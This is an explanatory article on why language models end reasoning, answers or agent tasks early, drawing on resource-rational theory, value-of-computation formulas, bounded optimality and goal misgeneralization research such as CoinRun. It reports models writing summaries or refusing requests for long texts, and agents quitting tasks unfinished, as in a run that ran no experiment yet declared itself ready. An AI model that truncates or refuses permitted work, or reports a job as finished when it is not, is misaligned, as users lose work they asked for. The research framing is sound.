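# Is Learned Effort Truncation in Language Models Rational Given Their Training Distribution?

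## What does it mean for a language model to cut its effort short?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write their answers piece by piece, and the length of an answer is determined along the way. They often stop early. A model may write two lines of reasoning for a problem that needs two pages, give five items when the user wanted eight, or report back with most of a job undone. Users tend to call this laziness. Resource-rational theory, which asks how to make the best use of limited computation, offers a more charitable reading. Computation uses resources, so it makes sense to stop when the expected benefit of the next step is too small to justify the resources it would use.

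A language model truncates its effort when it ends its reasoning, answer or task earlier than it could have, through its own choice of words rather than because of an outside limit. The term is neutral about whether stopping early is sensible or a bad habit.

### Ending is a prediction too

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) describes the usual way to build a vocabulary of tokens. The procedure starts with single characters, adds the most frequent adjacent pair as a new symbol, and repeats. Two rounds shorten the string "abcababc" from eight symbols to three. For English, this produces a vocabulary on the order of 10,000 tokens, in which most common words have their own token. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token. The software picks one, appends it to the text,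 and runs the model again.

A language model's vocabulary includes an end-of-sequence (EOS) token, which stands for no text. When the software picks it, the output ends. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (Newman, Hewitt and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a choice the model faces at every position, between a content token and the EOS token. The model's stopping policy is the rule that determines how likely the text is to end at that point, given the prompt and the text so far. This rule is implicit in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and no engineer writes it down.

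Even a small chance of ending at each token can make a long answer unlikely. If the end token had a constant 1% chance at each position, about 63% of texts would end within 100 tokens. For even odds of reaching 10,000 tokens, the chance would have to stay near 0.007% per position. These figures are illustrative, since in real models the chance varies and jumps where a sentence or section closes.

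Newman and colleagues also found that learning where to stop can make a network worse at continuing past the lengths it saw in training. They trained small networks to continue strings of balanced brackets, some with end tokens in the training data and some without, and then made them all keep going on strings ten times longer. The networks that had learned to predict endings scored 0.60 to 0.68 on closing brackets correctly, compared with 0.86 to 0.98 for the others. These were tiny models from before the chatbot era, and the advantage was much less consistent in German-to-English translation, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. But models still learn the end token from examples, like any other token, and they can learn to stop too early or too late. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) describes work on translation systems that gave short outputs too much probability and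 broke off, and on image-captioning models that learned from long captions and kept writing after they had covered everything in the picture.

### Reasoning traces and the two kinds of training

Many current models write a reasoning trace before they answer, in which they work on the problem, try things and check them. A special token closes the trace, and the answer follows. A reasoning model therefore has to decide when to stop reasoning as well as when to end its answer. *ThinkBrake* (2025) describes the closing token as competing at every step with whatever token would continue the reasoning. The model can stop late as well as early. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows a model that reached the right answer to a math problem after 500 tokens and then wrote 452 more before closing its trace.

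Models don't start out with a stopping policy that suits a user. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only learned to continue text from large collections of documents. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar year 2009. A model with further training stopped after two sentences. That further training comes in two main kinds.

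In imitation, developers collect demonstrations of good responses and adjust the model to make each next token in them more probable. Lambert calls this a per-token update. Developers normally train the end token the same way, so the model learns to stop where the demonstrator stopped, even if stopping there was unwise. The choice of demonstrations also determines whether the model writes out its reasoning at all. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one version of Mellum 2 trained on conversations with all reasoning removed, and another trained on conversations in which the final response came with its reasoning trace.

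In reinforcement learning, the model produces a complete response, a scoring rule gives the whole response a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward may come from a second model that predicts which response people would prefer, or from a check on whether the answer is right. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a simple version of training with the second kind of reward. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question and earned reward on each for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the required markers. Training then made attempts that scored above the average of the 16 more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

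That reward did not depend on length, yet responses grew steadily longer during training, and their length jumped when the team raised the cap on each attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Longer attempts evidently got more answers right, so rewarding correct answers also made the responses longer.

Training with a reward for correct answers affects effort differently from imitation. Stopping early lowers the model's reward only when continuing would have earned more. If all 16 attempts at a question fail in the same way, every score equals the average, so the question provides no training signal about how long to try. If developers also deduct reward for longer outputs (a length penalty), stopping early can increase the total reward even if the model gets a few more answers wrong.

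### A short trace, a short answer, an unfinished job

Effort truncation takes three forms, depending on what the model leaves incomplete.

A short reasoning trace is the hardest kind of truncation to notice, because many products hide the trace. Suppose a model gets a string of 101 ones and zeros and has to say which digit is more common. It might count through the string in its trace, or it might just write that there seem to be more ones and stop. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested tasks of this type on GPT-5.2. With reasoning on, the model was nearly always right, and its traces grew in proportion to the size of the problem. With reasoning off, its accuracy soon fell to the level of guessing, so an answer that skips the count is about as accurate as a guess.

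Readers can see when an answer has been abbreviated, as when a list ends in "and so on" or a chapter turns out to be an outline. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, quotes a model that was listing moves for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle: "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Researchers have disputed whether such stops explain the failures reported earlier on the puzzle. *LIFEBench* (2025) found that some models refused requests for very long texts or wrote a summary instead. Ma and Liu (2025) ran a small test on older models in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4o for a 1,000-word analysis and got about 326 words. When they told it to be as exhaustive as possible and made the sampling somewhat more random, they got 988. This was only one prompt, but it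 shows that the model could write at that length and by default didn't.

In these cases the decision to cut the effort short comes before the end token. Once a model has written "and so on", ending is the natural continuation. A stopping policy therefore includes every choice of words that makes an early ending fit, as well as the probability of the end token.

The third form occurs in agents, which are models that use tools to run code, search files or send messages. In the standard loop that Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* describes, a program carries out each tool call and returns the result to the model. The loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool, so an agent can quit just by writing a message. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports a run in which the model Qwen3.7-Max was given a complete research task. After four turns and about 65 seconds, it had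 sketched a hypothesis and the tests that might refute it. It then wrote that it was stopping and was "Ready for your next instruction". It had run no experiment, and it scored zero.

This kind of quitting becomes more common as tasks get larger. Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SkillHorizon*, gave five models 1,050 simulated business tasks of increasing size, each with a generous allowance of tool calls. Among failed runs in which the agent voluntarily submitted a final answer, the share that had met less than a quarter of the goals with more than half of the allowance unused rose from 2.4% for the smallest tasks to 54.0% for the largest.

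Stopping early is not necessarily a decision to save effort. *SHIELDA* (2025), a catalog of agent errors, defines "stopping too early" as ending a task before completing all the necessary steps, although nothing has visibly failed. It traces the error to premature judgments from partial signs of success. An agent that stops because it mistakes the task for finished looks the same from outside as one that stops because the rest isn't worth the effort. Small cues can also trigger a stop. Anthropic warns developers against inserting user text after every tool result, because Claude may follow the pattern of the user speaking at that point and end its turn with an empty reply.

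### When something else ends the text

A model's text sometimes breaks off because of a limit it didn't choose. Users and developers set limits on output, every model has a maximum amount of text it can handle at once, and tests of agents usually have a time limit. Anthropic's interface reports why each response stopped, such as Claude ending its turn, the response reaching the developer's token limit, or the response filling the model's capacity. Of these, only Claude ending its turn can be effort truncation.

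Confusing a model that cuts its effort short with one that runs out of output budget spoils measurements. *Same question, different history* (2026), an audit of how models answer questions about history, encountered this problem with the reasoning model GLM-5.1. The model often used its whole output budget on the reasoning trace, and it gave a complete answer in only about 23% of cases. Someone who looked only at the answers might have concluded that the model made very little effort, when it had reasoned for too long to fit the budget. After the auditors switched the reasoning off, the share of complete answers rose to about 95%.

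Agent tests differ widely in how much opportunity they give agents to quit early. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), 518 of 660 unresolved runs ended because a 90-minute limit expired while the agent was still working. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) had agents arrange care for simulated patients under a much looser limit of 150 actions per case, with a command for closing the case. Gemini 3.7 Flash took about 46 steps per case on average and reached all the required outcomes in only 38% of its runs, so many of its failures must have ended with actions left. A low rate of early exits under a tight limit is weak evidence of persistence, because the agents had little opportunity to quit.

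### What a token count can and cannot show

The usual measure of effort is the number of tokens a model writes, which is easy to obtain but rough. Models divide text into tokens differently, so the same sentence can have different token counts in different models. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) also cautions that a token count is not the same as the arithmetic performed, the time or energy used, or the price.

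Tokens also differ in how much they contribute. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, examined the successive layers of computation behind each token. Words like "and" tended to settle in the early layers, while the token after an equals sign often did not settle until the late ones. Across eight model variants and four sets of hard questions, accuracy correlated negatively with length (−0.59 on average) and positively with the share of late-settling tokens (0.69). These correlations rest on averages over just five groups of responses, which makes large values more likely, and hard questions probably produce both long traces and wrong answers. Still, length was not a reliable measure of reasoning quality. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, came to a similar view by mapping which claims in a trace supported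 which others. A trace's length had no significant correlation with how directly it led to the solution, and the extra tokens went mainly into checking. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, call token count "a coarse proxy" but use it because it is the standard measure and lets them compare results with earlier work.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared right and wrong answers from 25 models, excluding those cut off by a limit, and found that the wrong ones were 23% longer on average. GPT-5 used 11,856 tokens on its wrong answers and 6,370 on its right ones. Brevity is therefore not a simple sign that a model gave up, although a long failed attempt may still have ended short of what the problem required.

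Whether a short trace is efficient depends on the value of computation, defined in the theory as the benefit of further tokens minus the compute they would have used. *Reasoning about Reasoning* found that models could pick the largest number from a list, or tell whether two sequences were equal, almost perfectly with no trace, so an empty trace is right for those tasks. On the majority task, a model that writes no trace is guessing.

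Whether stopping early is worthwhile also depends on whose interests count. A training reward sets how heavily length counts against a response, but users weigh length differently. Someone who wants a quick fact is worse off waiting through a minute of needless reasoning, while someone who needs all eight items is worse off getting five. Stopping early may therefore be the best response to the reward and still serve the user poorly. It may also have served users well on the training tasks but serve them badly on a new one. To judge whether effort truncation is rational, we have to specify whose gains and losses the stopping policy is judged by, and in which situations.

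## When is it rational to stop computing?

Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) uses the sale of a house to discuss when to stop looking for something better. Offers come in one after another, and the owner has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Simon's seller regards $15,000 as acceptable and takes the first offer above it. The seller may miss a better offer this way, but can't compare offers that haven't been made yet.

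Simon called this threshold the aspiration level, a term he borrowed from psychology. It rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. In the Nobel lecture *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) uses the name satisficing for searching until an option meets the aspiration level, then stopping and choosing it.

Satisficing can save an enormous amount of work. Simon estimated that a chess game has about 10²⁴ legal continuations over sixteen moves, eight by each player, from a position in the middle of the game. In two positions he tried, looking for a good move instead of the best one required examining fewer than 100 continuations.

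Simon derived the best aspiration level for the house sale. On any day, the owner's acceptance price should equal what they can expect to get by refusing today and setting prices optimally from tomorrow on. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anywhere from $10,000 to $20,000, and the house must sell by day three. On day three the owner takes whatever comes, which is $15,000 on average, so on day two they should accept anything above $15,000. Half the time, the day-two offer is above that threshold, and such offers average $17,500. The other half of the time, the owner waits for day three and gets $15,000 on average. The expected price on reaching day two is therefore $16,250, which is the threshold for day one.

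This calculation requires the seller to know the odds of every future offer, and Simon doubted that people know this. A real seller starts with a high price, watches the offers and adjusts. Simon thought that in the long run this might even amount to optimal choice, with the costs of search included. In 1961 the economist George Stigler instead treated search as ordinary maximization, in which a buyer of a used car keeps looking until the cost of looking further equals the return. Simon objected that the buyer would then have to estimate those costs and returns when the situation was already too complicated to work out. An agent can stop at the right point without calculating it, and a language model's stopping policy has to work more like Simon's seller than Stigler's buyer.

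### The value of one more thought

Simon also remarked that if payoffs and the effort of searching were measured in the same units, there could be an "optimal degree of persistence". Computer scientists made this precise. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to 1968, when James Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed choosing computations by how much they are expected to improve a decision. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this into a theory called rational metareasoning, which they set out most fully in 1991. Metareasoning is reasoning about how to reason, including whether to continue.

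The central quantity is the value of computation (VOC). De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, who later built a training reward on the idea, give a formula that amounts to this:

VOC(c, b) = E[max over a of E(U(a) | b′)] − max over a of E(U(a) | b) − cost(c)

Here b is the agent's current state of belief, and a is an action it could take, such as giving a particular answer. U(a) is how good the result of that action would be. The agent doesn't know U(a) for certain, so it uses E(U(a) | b), the value it expects given its beliefs. The middle term, max over a of E(U(a) | b), is the value the agent expects if it stops now and picks the action that looks best.

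Here c is a computation, such as checking a step or writing another block of reasoning, that changes the agent's beliefs from b to b′. The agent can't know b′ beforehand, so the outer E in the first term averages over the possibilities, with the agent picking the action that looks best in each. The term cost(c) is the time, energy or money the computation uses, expressed in the same units as U.

The agent should therefore perform the computation with the highest VOC as long as that VOC is positive, and otherwise stop and act.

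Suppose an agent has an answer that is 60% likely to be right, and a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Another block of thought would raise the chance to 70% but carries a penalty of 0.15. The VOC is 0.70 − 0.60 − 0.15 = −0.05, so the agent should stop, even though more thought would improve the answer. If a right answer is worth 2, the VOC of the same block is 1.40 − 1.20 − 0.15 = +0.05, and the agent should continue. The VOC is zero when a right answer is worth 1.5. The size of the penalty matters just as much as the value of a right answer. If a right answer is worth 1, the agent should continue for any user whose penalty is below 0.10, so a model that learned to stop under a penalty of 0.15 stops too early for a user whose penalty is 0.05.

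The extra 10% comes entirely from the cases in which the agent switches answers. Suppose there are two candidate answers, A at 60% and B at 40%. There is a 75% chance that the block of thought raises A to 70%, and a 25% chance that it lowers A to 30%, in which case the agent switches to B, now at 70%. Either way, the final answer is 70% likely to be right. An agent that did the same thinking but always kept A would be right 60% of the time (0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30), the same as without the thinking. Under this formula, a computation that cannot change the choice has no value, even if it makes the agent more confident.

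### Why looking one step ahead stops too early

The worked example treats the next block as if it were the last. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), call this the single-step assumption. It makes the value of a computation much easier to estimate, but the estimate can be badly wrong.

Suppose an agent must decide whether the product of two numbers is positive, and is 60% confident that it is. A right answer is worth 1, and each block of thought subtracts 0.05 from the agent's payoff. One block is enough to work out the sign of one number, but this leaves the agent's confidence at 60% because the product also depends on the other sign. Working out both signs raises the chance of a right answer to 90%, allowing for slips. If the agent looks only one step ahead, it expects the first block to gain nothing and lose 0.05, so it stops. But the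 two blocks together would raise its expected payoff by 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. If the agent had already done the first block, it would do the second under the same one-step rule, because the second block would then add 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25.

The full definition of VOC avoids the mistake. According to *Learning to select computations* (2017), the gain from a computation should be calculated assuming that the agent continues optimally afterwards, and the cost should include all the computations in that optimal sequence. In the example, this gives the first block a VOC of +0.20.

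Hay and colleagues proved that when the one-step rule recommends continuing, continuing is optimal, but its recommendation to stop is reliable only if it would also recommend stopping in every state the agent could reach from there. In their simulation, an agent had to choose among 25 options with unknown success rates, with a penalty for each trial. Lowering the penalty soon stopped helping the one-step agent, because it quickly reached a position where no single trial could change its choice. An agent that considered many further trials, but only of one option at a time, did much better.

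A flawed stopping rule can still be useful. Russell and Wefald called the single-step assumption "untenable in general", but their Othello program used it and soundly beat a standard search program while examining far fewer positions.

Hay and colleagues also showed that an optimal agent's expected number of computations can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the example of the 60% answer, knowing the truth would add at most 0.40, so at a cost of 0.15 per block, the best policy uses at most about 2.7 blocks on average.

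An individual run can go on much longer. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between an option that succeeds half the time and another that succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. It can simulate the uncertain option as often as it likes. If the penalty per simulation is small enough, the best policy is to continue until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. This takes 3.6 simulations on average, but in about 1.7% of runs the agent is still undecided after ten. The total penalty can even exceed what the decision was worth. Continuing is still rational because past penalties can't be recovered, and when successes and failures are tied, another simulation is as worthwhile as it was at the start. A very long search therefore doesn't prove that the stopping policy is bad.

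### Why agents can't calculate the exact stopping point

To use the full VOC, an agent would have to foresee the sequences of thoughts it might have, and the number of possible sequences grows quickly with their length. A language model with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, for example, has 10⁴⁰⁰ possible 100-token continuations.

In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015), Lin, Kolobov and colleagues studied planners that must compute while the world changes, such as one on a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. They treated the choice between computing and acting as a second planning problem, whose states combine the state of the world with the state of the planner's computation. Formally, solving this larger problem takes at most polynomially longer than running the original planner.

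In practice it doesn't help. Their construction may require running the planner to the end to find out which states it passes through, and by then the agent has already done the thinking it was deciding whether to do. The construction also assumes that the agent knows in advance how each step will change the planner's state. Metareasoning takes time too, so the agent would need to decide how long to spend on it, then how long to spend on that decision, and so on. Horvitz and Breese (1990) had already pointed out in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* that resources used to decide how to solve a problem are no longer available for solving it.

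So any real agent needs a shortcut. At each step, Lin and colleagues' agent estimated how much one more round of planning would improve the plan, assuming no more planning would follow. Because it made a new estimate each time, it could still plan for many rounds.

Hay and colleagues tried a different shortcut in the board game Go. They modified a strong program so that it stopped simulating games when a rough upper limit on the value of another simulation fell below a fixed threshold. It saved the unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move, the modified program won 64% of its games against the standard method on a small board. Some of that advantage came from a better choice of which moves to simulate, not from the stopping rule. The advantage was smaller when simulations were scarce, because stopping early then led the program to choose poor moves.

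Running a simulation for one move in this program meant giving up whatever it could have contributed to a later move, which economists call an opportunity cost. The researchers couldn't calculate that cost exactly, so they played test games with various thresholds and kept one that worked. Setting a threshold from experience lets a program do the computationally heavy part of metareasoning beforehand instead of at each decision. Training adjusts a language model's stopping policy in a similar way, on a far larger scale.

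### The best program for the machine and its problems

If no agent can find the perfect stopping point in every case, perfect stopping is a poor standard for judging agents. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian proposed a standard that an agent can meet. They point out that a chess program that always finds the right move is useless if it takes 10⁵⁰ times too long. Optimizing the deliberation behind each move doesn't solve this problem, because the optimization also takes time, so they evaluate whole programs instead.

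Their definition has three ingredients: a machine M, a set of environments in which the agent may find itself, and a probability p(E) for each environment E. Let V(l, M, E) be the value of the results when program l runs on machine M in environment E. The value of the program is the average

V(l) = Σ p(E) · V(l, M, E),

and a program is bounded-optimal if no other program that can run on M has a higher average. At least one such program always exists when the number of possible programs is finite. It may contain no metareasoning at all. A fixed habit qualifies if nothing else that fits on the machine does better overall.

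Russell and Subramanian give an example with three decision procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce results worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is known to be ten seconds away, the best program runs the 7-second procedure. Suppose instead that the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between 0 and 10 seconds. The 7-second procedure then finishes in time 30% of the time and is worth 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 on average. The 5-second procedure finishes half the time and is worth 0.25. No sequence of the three does better, so running the 5-second procedure is optimal. Yet when the deadline comes after 7 seconds, as it does 30% of the time, this procedure gives a result worth 0.5 where 0.7 was available.

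When a model can't tell problems apart, the best stopping policy can still get some of them wrong. Suppose 100 questions look the same to a model after a short trace. Its current answer is right on 90 of them, and the other ten contain a trap that another block of thought would reveal. A right answer is worth 1 point, and each extra block carries a penalty of 0.15. Continuing on all 100 would gain 10 points and lose 15, so the best policy is to stop every time and get the ten trap questions wrong. Someone who looked only at those ten would see a model that repeatedly stopped when one more block would have corrected its answer.

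Which policy is best therefore depends on the choice of distribution. If 30 of the 100 questions contained traps, always stopping would give up 30 right answers to save computation worth only 15, so the same program would no longer be the best one. For a language model, the natural distribution to use is the mix of tasks in its training, which may differ from what users later ask.

Bounded optimality is hard to apply even in principle. Das, a computer scientist who favors it as a goal, points out that it isn't obvious how to specify the set of problems an agent should expect. Finding the best program for a given set is also usually intractable. Training isn't guaranteed to find the best program, so a trained model may stop too early or too late even on the kinds of tasks it trained on. Bounded optimality also doesn't settle whose interests count, since Russell and Subramanian treat the measure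 of value as something outside the agent that defines the designer's problem.

### From machines to minds

Psychologists adopted the idea to explain human thinking. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) proposes that people use mental strategies that make the best use of limited time and brainpower. In its formula, the resource-rational strategy maximizes the expected value of the result minus the expected cost of reaching it, which includes what the same time and attention could have achieved elsewhere.

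Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution, learning and development have mostly solved this optimization problem already, so people don't have to solve it before each decision. People use the solution, which is often a simple rule. Satisficing can be one of those rules. Someone who wants to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from might take the second without looking at the rest, because all its payoffs lie between $5.50 and $9.75. Lieder and Griffiths cite a proof by Andrew Caplin and colleagues (2011) that satisficing with an adaptive aspiration level is optimal for certain problems in which information is costly. Simon's satisficing and Stigler's maximization can therefore lead to the same stopping point.

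Because no one has complete knowledge of the environment, Lieder and Griffiths also define a looser standard, in which a strategy only has to be the best one given the information that experience and evolution have supplied. A person whose experience was misleading can be rational in this sense and still do badly. Likewise, a language model's early stop can be rational in this sense even if stopping was the wrong choice.

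Ecological rationality, a research program associated with the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, also grew out of Simon's work. Its supporters hold that people choose well with simple rules that exploit the structure of natural environments and ignore most of the available information. Both approaches judge a rule by how well it fits its environment, but they differ mainly in where the rule comes from. Researchers on ecological rationality typically propose a simple rule and study where it works. In a resource-rational analysis, researchers specify the problem, the available mental operations, and the time and effort each operation takes, then derive the best rule and compare it with what people do. The derivation gives a definite stopping point to test, but its accuracy depends on the assumptions about time and effort.

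### Do people stop at the right time?

Some of the clearest human evidence comes from simple perceptual decisions. In a typical experiment, people watch a cloud of moving dots and judge whether more are moving left or right. They set their own pace and try to earn as many points per second as they can. Looking longer makes each answer more accurate but leaves time for fewer answers.

The drift-diffusion model, the usual model of this task, adds up the difference in evidence between the two answers and responds when the total reaches a threshold. Rafal Bogacz and colleagues showed in 2006 that no other method reaches a given accuracy faster, and they derived the threshold that earns the most points per second.

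A simplified version shows how the best threshold depends on the value of time. Suppose each glance takes one unit of time and favors the right answer with probability two thirds. The person responds once one answer leads by a set number of glances (the threshold), gets a point if right, and waits through a pause before the next trial.

| Lead required | Right answers | Average glances | Points per 100 units, pause of 5 | Points per 100 units, pause of 20 |
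|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 1.0 | 11.1 | 3.17 |
| 2 | 80% | 3.6 | 9.3 | 3.39 |
| 3 | 89% | 7.0 | 7.4 | 3.29 |
| 4 | 94% | 10.6 | 6.0 | 3.08 |

With a short pause, the person should answer after a single glance and accept being wrong a third of the time, because another chance to score comes quickly. With a long pause, the person should wait until one answer leads by two. Waiting for a larger lead would improve accuracy further, but not by enough to justify the extra time.

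When researchers compared people with the optimal threshold, they found that people gather too much information before answering. Lieder and Griffiths cite a 2014 review by Philip Holmes and Jonathan Cohen for this result, and note that it goes against a common conclusion in research on judgment, that people think too little and decide too quickly. Gathering too much information may still be sensible for someone unsure of the best threshold. In the last column of the table, requiring a lead one step too high loses about 3% of the points, while requiring one a step too low loses about 6%. This is only an illustration, but it shows that a departure from the optimum can have a sensible explanation.

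In another well-known pattern, people seem to think too little. Suppose one button wins 70% of the time and another wins 30%. People tend to press each about as often as it wins, which gives a success rate of only 58%, compared with 70% for always pressing the better one. A person who imagined one outcome for each decision and went with it would behave this way. Imagining three outcomes and following the majority would raise the success rate to about 61%, so the two extra simulations are worthwhile only if the time and effort they take are worth less than about 0.03 of a win. Edward Vul and colleagues (2014) used this kind of reasoning to work out how many mental simulations a person with limited time should run. But always pressing the better button would win more often with hardly any thought, so the explanation works only if people do decide such things by simulation.

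People often fail to consider every option even when the information is free, and these are the hardest cases for the theory. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that this happens because attention is scarce, and they cite economic models in which ignoring free information is optimal once the attention needed to process it is counted. That is plausible, but experimenters can't directly observe how much weight to give attention. If they choose the weight to fit the behavior, they can make almost any stopping point look rational. Lieder and Griffiths themselves say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. They present the theory mainly as a method for turning assumptions about goals and the resources that thinking uses into predictions that experiments can contradict.

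## What separates a well-calibrated stop from a misgeneralized habit?

A language model meets one set of tasks and one price of length, meaning what one more token costs, in training, and often a different set and price when people use it. So there are two best stopping policies:

π_train = argmax over π of Σ p_train(x) · [R(π, x) − λ_train · n(π, x)]

π_use = argmax over π of Σ p_use(x) · [U(π, x) − λ_use · n(π, x)]

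Here x is a task together with its conditions, such as a cap on the output, and p(x) is how often it comes up. R is the reward that the result receives in training, and U is the result's value to the user. Policy π uses n tokens on the task, and λ is the penalty for each token. The sum runs over all tasks, and "argmax" denotes the policy with the highest total. As in bounded optimality, the candidates include only policies that the model's network can carry out.

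Training pushes the model toward the first policy, although the second serves the user better. Because the two policies differ, there are three kinds of stop.

A stop is calibrated when, given the information available to the model at that point, the expected benefit to the user of further computation is too small to justify continuing in that situation. A calibrated stop can therefore still leave a wrong answer. This definition doesn't depend on how the stop came about, so even a crude habit produces calibrated stops as long as the tasks resemble the ones that formed it.

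A stop is miscalibrated when it is optimal under the training reward but not under the user's actual trade-off between effort and results. This can happen even on tasks identical to those in training, if λ_train is higher than λ_use or R gives too little credit for the part the model leaves out. In imitation learning, R effectively measures how closely the text matches a demonstration, so a stop copied from a hurried demonstrator can also be miscalibrated.

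A stop is misgeneralized when the cue that triggers it accompanied high effort or low benefit in training but no longer does. The learned trade-off between effort and benefit may be right, but the tasks have changed in a way that makes the cue misleading.

This classification is this reference's own synthesis, not an established one. The kinds can overlap, since a model may both misjudge whether more effort is worthwhile and rely on an outdated cue in the same conversation.

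### The same early stop with different causes

In an invented example, a model partway through a long list can either break off with "and so on" or continue to the end. A complete list is worth 1 more than a broken-off one, and continuing carries a penalty of 0.2. In training, a hard cutoff ended most long outputs, so continuing produced a complete list only 10% of the time. The expected value of continuing, relative to breaking off, was therefore 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so breaking off was right.

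People then use the model in a product that has no cutoff, where continuing succeeds 90% of the time. The expected value of continuing is now 0.9 − 0.2 = +0.7. If the model still stops whenever a list gets long, the user loses 0.7 on average each time.

Suppose instead that a fraction q of users' products have the cutoff, and the model can't tell which. Continuing is then worth 0.7 − 0.8q on average, which is positive as long as q is below 87.5%. So even a model that had to follow one rule for all users should finish its lists unless cutoffs were very common.

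A different training history can produce the same stop. Suppose training had no cutoff, but a length penalty subtracted 1.0 from the value of continuing. Continuing was then worth 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1 in training, but it is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = +0.7 to a user who would subtract only 0.2 for the extra length. The two values are the same as before, but this time the stop reflects too large a penalty for length.

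Incomplete learning can also cause errors, even when there is no gap between training and use. The model may not have found the best policy even for its training tasks. If it never happened to finish a long list during training, it was never rewarded for doing so. Lieder and Griffiths note a similar limit on human adaptation. People need enough relevant experience to learn, and they face little pressure to find the best strategy when many perform almost equally well.

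The other is a false belief about the remaining budget. "Belief" here means only an internal representation of how much room is left that influences when the text ends. A model with room for thousands more tokens may represent the budget as a few hundred. Its policy could be a good one for that mistaken estimate.

| Cause of the early stop | Value of continuing in training | Value of continuing in use |
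|---|---|---|
| None: the cutoff still applies (calibrated) | 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 | 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 |
| Length penalty too high (mispriced) | 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1 | 0.9 − 0.2 = +0.7 |
| Cutoff gone, habit remains (misgeneralized) | 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 | 0.9 − 0.2 = +0.7 |
| Incomplete learning | 0.9 − 0.2 = +0.7 | 0.9 − 0.2 = +0.7 |
| False belief about the budget | −0.1 with little room, +0.7 with plenty | +0.7, but the model acts as if it were −0.1 |

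In the last four rows, the user gets the same broken-off list and loses the same 0.7, but the different causes need different fixes. If the length penalty was too high, lowering it fixes the problem. If the model misgeneralized, the penalty was already right, and the developers would need to train on long lists that the model has room to finish. If the model has a false belief about how much room it has, telling it the correct amount might be enough.

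### A coin at the end of every level

The idea of a misgeneralized stop borrows from research on game-playing agents. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it must avoid enemies and obstacles and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

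In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but behaves as if it were pursuing something other than the intended reward. *CoinRun* (2023) defines this in terms of the intended reward, R, and some other reward, R′. The agent acts like a maximizer of R′ both in training and afterwards, but a maximizer of R would have acted the same way only in training.

A habit can misgeneralize only if the training environment contains a proxy, something that correlates with reward during training but not later. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy when it is easier to learn than the real objective. It can be hard to predict which proxy an agent will learn. They trained one agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so color had mattered more than shape.

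Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the definition beyond reinforcement learning. They require that the system still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning or a better prompt would bring it out, and that its behavior fit some other goal. The system doesn't have to represent that goal internally or "desire" to pursue it. They distinguish this from specification gaming, in which the designers' reward was flawed. A stop learned from a reward that penalized effort by the wrong amount is close to specification gaming, whereas a misgeneralized stop can occur even when the reward was correct.

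Two of their examples come close to stopping behavior. In one, agents in a simple grid game collected apples for reward and could pick up shields against monsters. One agent trained only on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always around. In 200-step episodes, it kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone and collected fewer apples than an agent trained on the longer episodes. Gathering shields made sense early in the task but not later, and the agent had seldom seen the later part in training. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem.

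The other example concerns when to stop asking questions. The researchers prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, with ten dialogues about expressions such as "j + o − 6". Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the model was supposed to ask for their values before answering. It also handled expressions with one or three unknowns. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" The prompt included an instruction to give the answer once all values were known, but every example dialogue had at least one question before the answer.

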